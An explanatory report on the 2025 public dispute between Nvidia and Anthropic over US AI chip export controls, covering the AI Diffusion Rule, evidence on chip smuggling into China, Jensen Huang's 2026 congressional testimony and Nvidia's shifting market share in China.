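# The 2025 dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic over chip smuggling and export controls on China

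## What did Anthropic and Nvidia say in May 2025?

In 2025 Nvidia and Anthropic disagreed publicly over how far the United States should restrict foreign sales of the chips that AI systems run on. Nvidia designs most of those chips, and Anthropic develops AI models, including the assistant Claude. On 30 April 2025 Anthropic endorsed a rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries, and said that smugglers had hidden processors in fake pregnancy bellies and packed other chips with live lobsters. Nvidia replied the next day, through the business broadcaster CNBC, that American firms should stop telling "tall tales". CNBC called the exchange a "rare public clash" in a report republished as Newsio's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling tall tales* (2025). Anthropic was also Nvidia's customer. Nvidia's hardware runs most of the world's AI models, including Anthropic's, according to TechRepublic's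 *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025).

### The controls already in force

Export controls are US rules that forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In October 2022 it began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it closed gaps in that rule. According to the trade bulletin *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), the new rules kept the licence requirement for all of China, extended the controls to more chips and more countries, and took effect on 17 November 2023. Throughout, the controls were meant to keep Chinese companies short of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting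 GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls as growing steadily since 2022, though "in fits and starts".

Nvidia adapted by designing weaker chips that it could still sell in China. It shipped about a million of the best known, the H20, to China in 2024, for about $12 billion. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped these sales by requiring a licence for the H20 as well. It allowed them to resume in July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). The dispute with Anthropic therefore took place during the few months when Nvidia could not sell even the H20 in China.

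### The AI Diffusion Rule

The companies were arguing about more than China. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration had issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to the whole world. Its main target was diversion, in which a company in a third country buys chips lawfully and then passes them on to a buyer who is barred from having them. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, BIS could not watch every buyer abroad, so it would limit the total supply to leave less surplus that might be diverted to China.

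The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies, among them Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit |
| 2 | Most other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | A fixed allocation for each country, with extra for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence |

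The rule measured computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip that BIS bars from export to China. Each Tier 2 country could import computing power equal to 49,901 H100s through 2027, worth about $1.25 billion by CSIS's estimate. This limit covered the whole period, so a country that reached it in 2025 would have to wait. Companies in Tier 2 that met strict security conditions and cut their supply ties with China could apply for more, up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American companies could also build data centres in Tier 2 countries, but could put no more than 7% of their compute in any one country.

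Small orders were exempt from most of these restrictions. A Tier 2 buyer could acquire up to 1,699 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, without a licence. The buyer had to notify BIS, but the chips did not count against the country's allocation. This worried people concerned about smuggling, because thirty buyers who each stayed just under the limit could bring in about 51,000 H100s, more than the whole national allocation, without using any of it. But the limit was a fixed amount of computing power, so it allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. A buyer could acquire only about 740 of Nvidia's B200s, or 450 of the later GB300s.

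BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Anthropic and Nvidia both wrote and lobbied with that deadline in mind.

### Anthropic's case for the rule

On 29 April Anthropic sent the Commerce Department its formal response, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its argument starts from scaling laws, the regular relation researchers have found between an AI system's performance and its size, training data and training compute. If performance rises with compute, whoever has the most and best chips can build the strongest systems. Anthropic added that the compute used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010.

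The power of AI chips doubles about every two years, so a country that the rule limited to a fixed level of technology would fall further behind with each new generation of American chips. Anthropic wrote that by 2027 such a country might pay ten times as much to train a model. It did not expect Chinese manufacturers to fill the gap soon. According to figures in the submission, Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

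Anthropic cited Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, who had described the embargo on high-end chips as his main constraint and said that Chinese labs might need up to four times the computing power of American ones to reach the same result. His statements are good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese labs, but weaker evidence that they would keep China behind, because DeepSeek had come close to the leading American models anyway, partly with chips it acquired before the controls applied. Huang soon drew the opposite conclusion from Anthropic and called the controls a failure.

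Anthropic saw the matter as urgent because it expected what it called powerful AI, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as early as late 2026 or 2027. It thought that the first nation to build such systems would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", so in its view a few months' delay in 2025 would matter a great deal. Anthropic therefore asked that the rule stay in place, with its deadlines unchanged, even if the administration decided to revise it. Its practical concern was that Chinese firms would stockpile chips during any pause, as they had before the H20 licence requirement arrived, when they ordered 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion.

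Anthropic also made an industrial argument. The United States had let the production of solar panels and batteries move abroad, and Anthropic feared that cheap power and foreign subsidies would draw AI data centres away too. It argued that the limits on Tier 2 countries would push that construction back to the United States. This argument has little to do with smuggling, and it would apply even to a Tier 2 country from which no chips had been smuggled.

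The blog post of 30 April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), condensed all this for the public and listed three proposals for strengthening the rule:

- Tier 2 countries with secure data centres could obtain more chips by signing agreements with the US government to prevent smuggling. In the longer submission Anthropic also wanted such an agreement to be compulsory for any country at high risk of smuggling that hosted a data centre with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
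- BIS would lower the exemption of 1,700 H100s, so that smugglers could not split a large purchase into several orders just under the limit. Anthropic named no new figure and left that to the officials who review export licences.
- Congress and the administration would give BIS more money for enforcement.

Press reports described this as a call for tighter controls. That is a fair summary, although the first proposal would have loosened controls for some countries.

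### How the lobsters came in

The stories that made the dispute famous take up half a sentence in the submission. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had found creative ways around the controls, "including hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips Nvidia sells for AI.) Each story has a footnote to a technology news site, and the submission has more than fifty footnotes in all. Anthropic used the same words in the blog post, in the second of three sentences on smuggling, the last of its four "key facts". Several news reports slightly misquoted Anthropic's wording as "packed alongside live lobsters".

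The submission then turned to much larger cases. Anthropic cited a South Korean company that had sent 53,000 banned chips to China between 2020 and 2023, and a case in Singapore in which prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips. It also cited reporting that several smuggling operations regularly handled deals of more than $100 million. Anthropic based its argument for a worldwide licence requirement on the use of shell companies in third countries. That argument did not depend on whether the stories about baby bumps and lobsters were true. Those stories added colour, but they were easy for Nvidia to attack.

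### Nvidia's reply

In the first sentence of a three-sentence statement to CNBC on Thursday 1 May, an Nvidia spokesperson said that "American firms should focus on innovation and rise to the challenge", and should not "tell tall tales" about the smuggling of "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in "baby bumps" or "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia was objecting only that these two anecdotes were physically implausible. In the statement as the press quoted it, Nvidia did not mention shell companies, the Singapore case or the exemption for small orders, and it did not deny smuggling in general, though a reader could think it had.

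In the second sentence, the spokesperson said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and "highly capable AI experts at every layer of the AI stack", meaning everything from chips to finished applications. If skilled people can make up for missing chips, or design their own, then withholding American chips would delay China less than Anthropic supposed. The statement gave no figures on how much talent can substitute for compute. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, also spoke of China's strength in AI in Washington that week. He told reporters that China was "not behind" and praised Huawei as "incredible in computing and network technology", TechRepublic reported.

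Nvidia's statement ended with the line that sounded most like an accusation: "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* in *Fortune*, took it to mean that Anthropic was trying to manipulate regulators, and other outlets read it similarly. That reading is natural because the statement's first sentence was plainly aimed at Anthropic. But the subject of the last sentence is America, so Nvidia could equally have meant that the country would not win a technological race by regulation, which is a criticism of policy rather than of Anthropic's motives.

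In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* that "National security is bigger than the interest of any single company", a fairly clear reference to Nvidia's sales. The company stood by its submission and its support for "strong and balanced export controls", and cited the "well-documented issue of shell companies, smuggling, and other illegal loopholes". It did not repeat the claims about baby bumps and lobsters, but it did not withdraw them either.

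### Huang's warning to Congress

Huang made Nvidia's fuller case to lawmakers the same Thursday, in a closed-door meeting with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Warns US Lawmakers*, which relays a Reuters report. He said American chip companies were already being pushed out of China, and that if the AI Diffusion Rule took effect without large changes, "we will be forced to similarly retreat from the rest of the world". He argued that "our absence will not stop demand", because Huawei was already building AI data centres in third countries and would take each market Nvidia left. Huang had sounded more hopeful a day or so earlier, when he told the press that the administration should help "accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world", Fortune reported.

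The warning, taken literally, overstated what the rule would do. Nvidia could have sold without limit in the 18 countries of Tier 1, and up to the allocation everywhere in Tier 2. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS estimated that the United States and Tier 1 had more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity. But Huang had a legitimate complaint about growth. Malaysia, a Tier 2 country, was on course to expand its data-centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, and Nvidia had a $4.3 billion partnership there. CSIS also shared part of his political worry, warning that countries Washington deliberately kept a generation behind would look for other suppliers or build their own systems. It did not think, however, that Huawei could replace Nvidia in the short term.

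### What became of the rule

The Commerce Department dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave reasons close to Nvidia's: the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it. The bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. On the same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. It also issued guidance on protecting supply chains against diversion, so it had not dismissed the problem Anthropic described.

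Anthropic had asked the Commerce Department not to pause the rule, but the department stopped enforcing it altogether. The rule remained law for another year and a half, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" until the department completed a formal repeal. The decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), also held that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the unenforced regulation, since the government has five years to bring a case.

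The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in a new rule that BIS (2026) presented mainly as a way to stop companies in restricted countries from using, over the internet, chips that they may not import. Morrison Foerster explain that the new rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason for the requirement was diversion, and companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. According to Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, the repeal also removed the tiers and the exemption for small orders. For local buyers in those five countries, the rules for small orders are therefore stricter than under the lower threshold that Anthropic had proposed. Most other Tier 2 countries no longer face a national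 limit.

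## Were chips being smuggled, and in the ways Anthropic described?

Smugglers were taking restricted Nvidia chips into China while the two companies argued in the spring of 2025. In December 2026, Huang told the Senate he believed such smuggling was going on. The two incidents Nvidia mocked did happen, but they were bad examples because neither involved AI chips.

### The baby bump and the lobsters

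The article that Anthropic cited for the baby bump mentions "over 200 Intel Alder Lake CPUs" in its title, and US export controls did not cover those processors. Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022) reports that Chinese customs officers stopped the woman on 25 November 2022 as she crossed from Macau into the mainland city of Zhuhai. She said she was five or six months pregnant but looked further along, and she was carrying 202 processors and nine smartphones. Liu's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* identified the processors from a photograph as Intel's 12th-generation chips, which people buy for desktop and gaming computers. The US controls of October 2022 applied to advanced AI chips, and Intel could still sell ordinary PC processors in China.

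She was probably trying to avoid import taxes, which Bloomberg gave as the usual reason for smuggling iPhones from Macau and Hong Kong. But Bloomberg also described a grey market that had grown up in China during the global chip shortage, where some parts sold at enormous mark-ups.

The lobster case came five months later. Hong Kong Customs (2023) announced that on 28 April 2023 officers searched a private car leaving by the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. The driver had declared it empty, but officers found 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot and arrested both men in the car. The announcement treats the case as one of undeclared cargo and does not mention export controls.

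The "high-value" cards appear to be Nvidia Quadro K2200s, an entry-level model from 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* put their price at $160 each. All 70 were therefore worth about $11,000 of the roughly $76,500 load, so the lobsters may well have been worth more than the cards. Tom's Hardware also gave tax as a likely motive, since Hong Kong has no sales tax and the mainland charges up to 13%.

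The geography also weakens Anthropic's account. Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. Anyone who had got a restricted chip to Hong Kong had therefore already evaded the American controls, and driving it over the bridge would only have evaded customs.

Anthropic wrote that smugglers used these methods "to circumvent export controls", which is wrong for both of its examples. Nvidia was also wrong to call them "tall tales", because the incidents were real and, as TechSpot pointed out at the time, there were photographs of both hauls. Nvidia's literal point about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" is more accurate, since nobody in either case had hidden an AI server. Yet people do smuggle real AI chips in small quantities, and Anthropic could have found a true example. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks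 AI trends, lists cases including a college student with six A100s and a Shenzhen merchant with 60. The A100 is an older Nvidia AI chip that the controls cover, and one traveller could carry six of them.

### Anthropic's larger cases

The South Korean case has a similar flaw. By Anthropic's figures, the 53,000 chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders implies a price of about $23,500 per H100, so $12 million would have bought only about 510. The scheme also began in August 2020, more than two years before the United States restricted AI chips. These were almost certainly a different kind of chip, restricted for a different reason. Anthropic did not say what they were, and readers of a submission about AI computing power would naturally have assumed they were AI chips.

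The $390 million case in Singapore is much stronger. Epoch AI's list has two entries, Aperia and Li Ming, that appear to be the two halves of this case, at $250 million and $140 million. Epoch AI counts them together as about 15,600 H100s, and this time the price fits AI hardware.

The fraud case over US servers is good evidence that someone obtained a great many servers dishonestly, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek received them. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors had named DeepSeek as the recipient, but the headline of the Reuters report it cited doesn't mention DeepSeek or China. Prosecutors can charge a buyer with fraud for deceiving a supplier without showing who finally received the goods.

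Anthropic's last claim, that several operations regularly handled deals of more than $100 million, was based on reporting by the technology news site The Information. Data that Epoch AI later collected is consistent with the claim. Three brokers on Epoch AI's list, who go by Leslie Zhou, William and Mike, each sold chips for between $103 million and $230 million.

### What Huang denied

Nvidia's spokesperson had mocked two anecdotes. Huang went further and argued that "there's no evidence" of chips being diverted to China, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026) recalls. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he had said he was certain about this.

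Some evidence is in his favour. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell them on to data centres and cloud providers, so it often has no direct dealings with the final user. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had suggested in late 2023 that the volume of smuggling was still fairly low. Nvidia also made checks. William's $120 million order was so big that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation on site, although Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

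By 2025, newspapers had published evidence of chip smuggling. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips in China and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000 chips. Sellers can exaggerate, and these reports did not show how many chips had arrived. Huang's claim that there was "no evidence" was still not defensible, though he could fairly have said that nobody knew the scale.

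### How many chips?

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. It gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled in.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways, the first of which starts with supply. Researchers added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips. Many were newer models, so their combined computing power equalled that of about 282,000 H100s. The researchers lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a central estimate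 of 530,000.

The researchers' other calculation started with the market inside China. They multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave 700,000 chips. They ran both calculations many times with values drawn at random from each range and combined the results, giving more weight to the supply-side calculation.

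The assumed detection rate affects the estimate most and has the least support. Epoch AI based it partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and said the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. That range alone can change the estimate eightfold. The agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the cases appear on both lists and much of the rest comes from the same few newspaper investigations.

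Other estimates are lower but overlap. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its market calculation on the CNAS one.

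Smuggling appears to have tripled in the year of the dispute, from the equivalent of about 159,000 H100s in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. One reason was that the US began requiring licences for H20 exports to China in April 2025, which made smuggled chips more attractive. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in the three months that followed.

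### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The big cases follow a similar pattern. A company in a third country, with no obvious tie to China, orders servers and tells the supplier that it will use them itself. Either the paperwork is false or the company is little more than a shell. Brokers then pass the servers on, and nothing has to be disguised at the border.

Two such cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and no court has ruled on either. In the larger one, US prosecutors indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that could not have used so many, and that brokers diverted most of them to China. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025. If that is right, one of the largest known shipments was under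 way in the same weeks that Nvidia was dismissing Anthropic's smuggling claims as "tall tales".

Defendants have admitted to far less. The clearest example on the list is a case involving the company Hao Global, in which a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Between 2023 and late 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Epoch AI took the figure of 50,000 missing processors from Bloomberg's reporting, and allows that none of them may have gone to China. The missing chips could be in storage or in a building that nobody counted.

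*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, draws on *New York Times* reporting to describe other odd features of Megaspeed's history. In the autumn of 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won the Chinese technology company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper.

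This history raises the separate legal questions of whether chips physically went to China and whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company. If it was, suppliers needed a licence even for chips that never left Malaysia. Having Alibaba as a customer doesn't settle either question, because US rules at the time generally let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025 while still defending its dealings with the company as routine, and later gave the Commerce Department an incomplete account of what it had sold. Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, McGuire writes. The Justice Department has since opened a criminal investigation, according to *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026). The Commerce Department has also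 put seven South-East Asian firms on its trade blacklist, including three that share the Megaspeed name. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

### Huang's testimony in December 2026

Huang answered questions from two House committees in private on 1 December 2026, and from the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. Lawmakers also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang's position changed between the two sessions, and Hanson compared the written statements line by line.

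He wrote to the House that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge," but told the Senate in writing, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." The second statement describes only his past belief, so later proof of diversion would not make it false. He added that he had seen the recent reports and wanted to get to the bottom of them. He also told the House that he believed Nvidia had complied with all applicable export control laws. He left that assurance out of his Senate statement, where he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

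Huang conceded the general point that chips were being smuggled. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after the closed session that Huang "now agrees that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China". In public, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he placed the smuggling further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) summarises his defence as being that Nvidia didn't know.

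That defence may be true. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But the defence is hard to test from Huang's answers. CBS News reported that he spent much of the nearly 12-hour House session saying he did not know or did not recall. When senators asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he gave no clear answer, though he told them he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025. McGuire sees at least "a massive compliance failure" and considers the number of diverted chips the most important missing fact.

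### Would a licence have stopped it?

By the time Huang testified, the government had closed the gap that let suppliers ship to Megaspeed. The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for sales to local buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt, but exporters must report them. Exporters worldwide also now need a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that rents Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster says data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. This provision will hurt Chinese developers who train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

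The AI Diffusion Rule would have caught much of the same trade eighteen months earlier if the administration had enforced it. Megaspeed's imports were far too large for the small-order exemption, and its 136,000 processors would have exceeded the combined Tier 2 allocations of Singapore and Malaysia. So Anthropic was right that the rule targeted the main smuggling route, even though the company's most memorable examples did not involve it.

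The AI Diffusion Rule would not have stopped all the smuggling. Megaspeed had been importing chips since 2023, and much of the alleged Supermicro traffic of April and May 2025 would have left before the 15 May deadline. Smaller smugglers could have used the rule's exemption for orders of up to 1,699 H100s. Another case on Epoch AI's list, ALX Solutions, involved about 1,600, which supports Anthropic's argument for a lower limit.

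Under either rule, an official who receives an application must still work out who really owns the buyer, and Megaspeed's ownership is still disputed after years of scrutiny. McGuire points out that the controls also don't stop anyone from selling AI chips to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers, Aivres, was such a company. It is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist. Aivres would now need a licence to ship to Singapore, but its suppliers still don't need one to sell to Aivres.

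## Had the export controls failed, as Jensen Huang said?

Nvidia lost much of its Chinese market because of the controls, but the evidence that they failed in their purpose of holding back Chinese AI is weaker than Huang claimed. He spoke to reporters on 21 May 2025 at Computex, a technology trade show in Taipei, three weeks after Nvidia's "tall tales" statement. "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure," he said, according to SpaceDaily's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to 50%, from nearly 95% when Joe Biden became president in 2021. He added that Chinese chipmakers were talented and determined, and that the controls had given them "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

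### How the controls might help Huawei

Huang's argument, like his warning to Congress earlier that month, starts with demand. China's AI researchers keep working whether or not Nvidia can sell to them. "If they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own," he said (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). So they buy the second-best chips, often Huawei's. Huawei can spend the revenue on designing better ones, and its customers write their software for Huawei hardware, which makes them harder to win back. eWeek's *Jensen Huang* describes this as the longer-term danger for Nvidia. Once Huawei is large enough, it can also sell abroad, and other countries may build their AI on Chinese technology.

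In a written statement to the House in December 2026, Huang again argued that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to the mobile networks for which Huawei became a leading supplier.

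By then Huang was asking for less than his Computex remarks might suggest. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate, he said America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Mollman and Feldman report that he told senators older generations should be allowed to compete abroad if the government agreed, which Senator Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable". He also accepted that national security must determine which sales the government permits (Curi, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws GOP rebuke after 12-hour grilling*). Huang was arguing about where to set the limit on exports, which is hard to reconcile with the view that limits as such had failed.

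The first half of Huang's argument is well supported, since Chinese buyers did turn to Huawei. The second half depends on whether extra sales would let Huawei make many more chips, and better ones. Huawei was probably limited more by manufacturing than by money. Anthropic cited a projection that China would invest $76 billion in its chip supply chain over 2025 and 2026, while Nvidia sold about $12 billion worth of H20s there in 2024. Other export controls kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. According to Anthropic, only about a fifth of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips came out free of defects, with no improvement between 2020 and 2025.

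Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a July 2026 policy statement, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." If the equipment controls hold, Huawei can't turn all its new revenue into better chips. Huang's argument that export controls failed becomes stronger if the equipment reaches China anyway.

The comparison with 5G has a similar weakness, because a company that cannot meet demand at home has few AI chips to export. In 2026, Huang said China had "all the chips they need", Fox Business reported. But he also told CNBC that "demand in China is quite large", according to eWeek. Chinese buyers were also still paying smugglers for Nvidia's chips.

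### What the 95% and 50% measure

News reports of the Computex remarks refer only to China's AI chip market, without making clear whether Huang was counting chips, revenue or computing power. Nvidia's share of each can change differently. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang* (2025) noted that Nvidia's average prices in China fell because it could sell only its weaker chips there. Its share of revenue could therefore fall faster than its share of chips.

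Huang measured the decline from the start of Biden's term in January 2021, 21 months before the first controls on AI chips, so some of it may have come before them. In a 2026 interview with the Associated Press, quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), he instead gave 95% as the share Nvidia held before the controls shut it out. Sales can also rise while market share falls if the market is growing, so the decline does not show that Nvidia was selling fewer chips than in 2021.

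The market research firm IDC measures this more precisely by counting the AI chips that suppliers ship for data centres in China. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of these shipments and Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

| Supplier | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1.21 million | 678,000 | 34% |
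| Huawei | more than 300,000 | 572,000 | 28% |

The 2025 figure for Nvidia is calculated from IDC's finding that its shipments fell by 44%. The same data allow a rough check on Huang's figure of 50%. All other suppliers together shipped about 740,000 chips in the first half of 2026. If they had shipped as many a year earlier, Nvidia's share at the time of Computex would have been about 54%. Its share was probably higher, because nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped fewer chips in 2025 than in 2026. So Huang's figure was about right, or a little low. He appears to be the only source for the 95% figure.

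In October 2025 Huang went further, saying "We went from 95% market share to 0%" and that Nvidia was "100% out of China" (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). But IDC's count for the following half-year shows that Nvidia chips were still arriving in large numbers. Huang may have meant only Nvidia's own sales to Chinese customers at the time.

IDC did not specify which products it counted or say whether they included the newer B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia is not allowed to sell those two chips to China, so if IDC included them, part of Nvidia's measured market share consists of smuggled goods. Most of the 678,000 chips were probably not licensed sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. Nvidia said that those sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue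 in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Even if that revenue had been $100 billion, 1% would have bought only about 43,000 chips at the price of an H100. The quarter overlaps with only part of IDC's half-year, but the difference is so large that most of the chips were probably cheaper models, older stock, chips that came through other countries or other products.

### Washington's restrictions and Beijing's

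Huang blamed American policy for the lost sales. He was right about the spring of 2025, when the US government halted H20 exports, but less so after the summer, because the US government relaxed its restrictions and the Chinese government began to discourage purchases.

In August 2025, a month after letting H20 sales resume, the Trump administration granted export licences for certain Nvidia and AMD chips in return for 15% of the revenue. Ma wrote that Chinese regulators then reportedly told domestic technology companies not to buy the chips Nvidia had designed to meet American limits. So when Huang complained in October that American policy had lost the United States one of the world's largest markets, Nvidia faced obstacles from both governments.

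In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that let its officials consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This was a large change in policy because the H200, unlike the H20, had not been weakened for China. The newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, remained off limits.

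Few H200s reached Chinese customers under these licences. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its American licences covered. *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to import the chips. Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei.

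Better Chinese chips explain some of the change, but probably not most of it. If Chinese companies had preferred Huawei's chips, Beijing would have had little need to discourage them from buying Nvidia's. By July 2026, Chinese makers had more than half of the market, but Nvidia still dominated frontier training, the building of the most capable models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Frontier training uses thousands of chips together for weeks, so weak software or unreliable hardware causes more trouble there than in running finished models.

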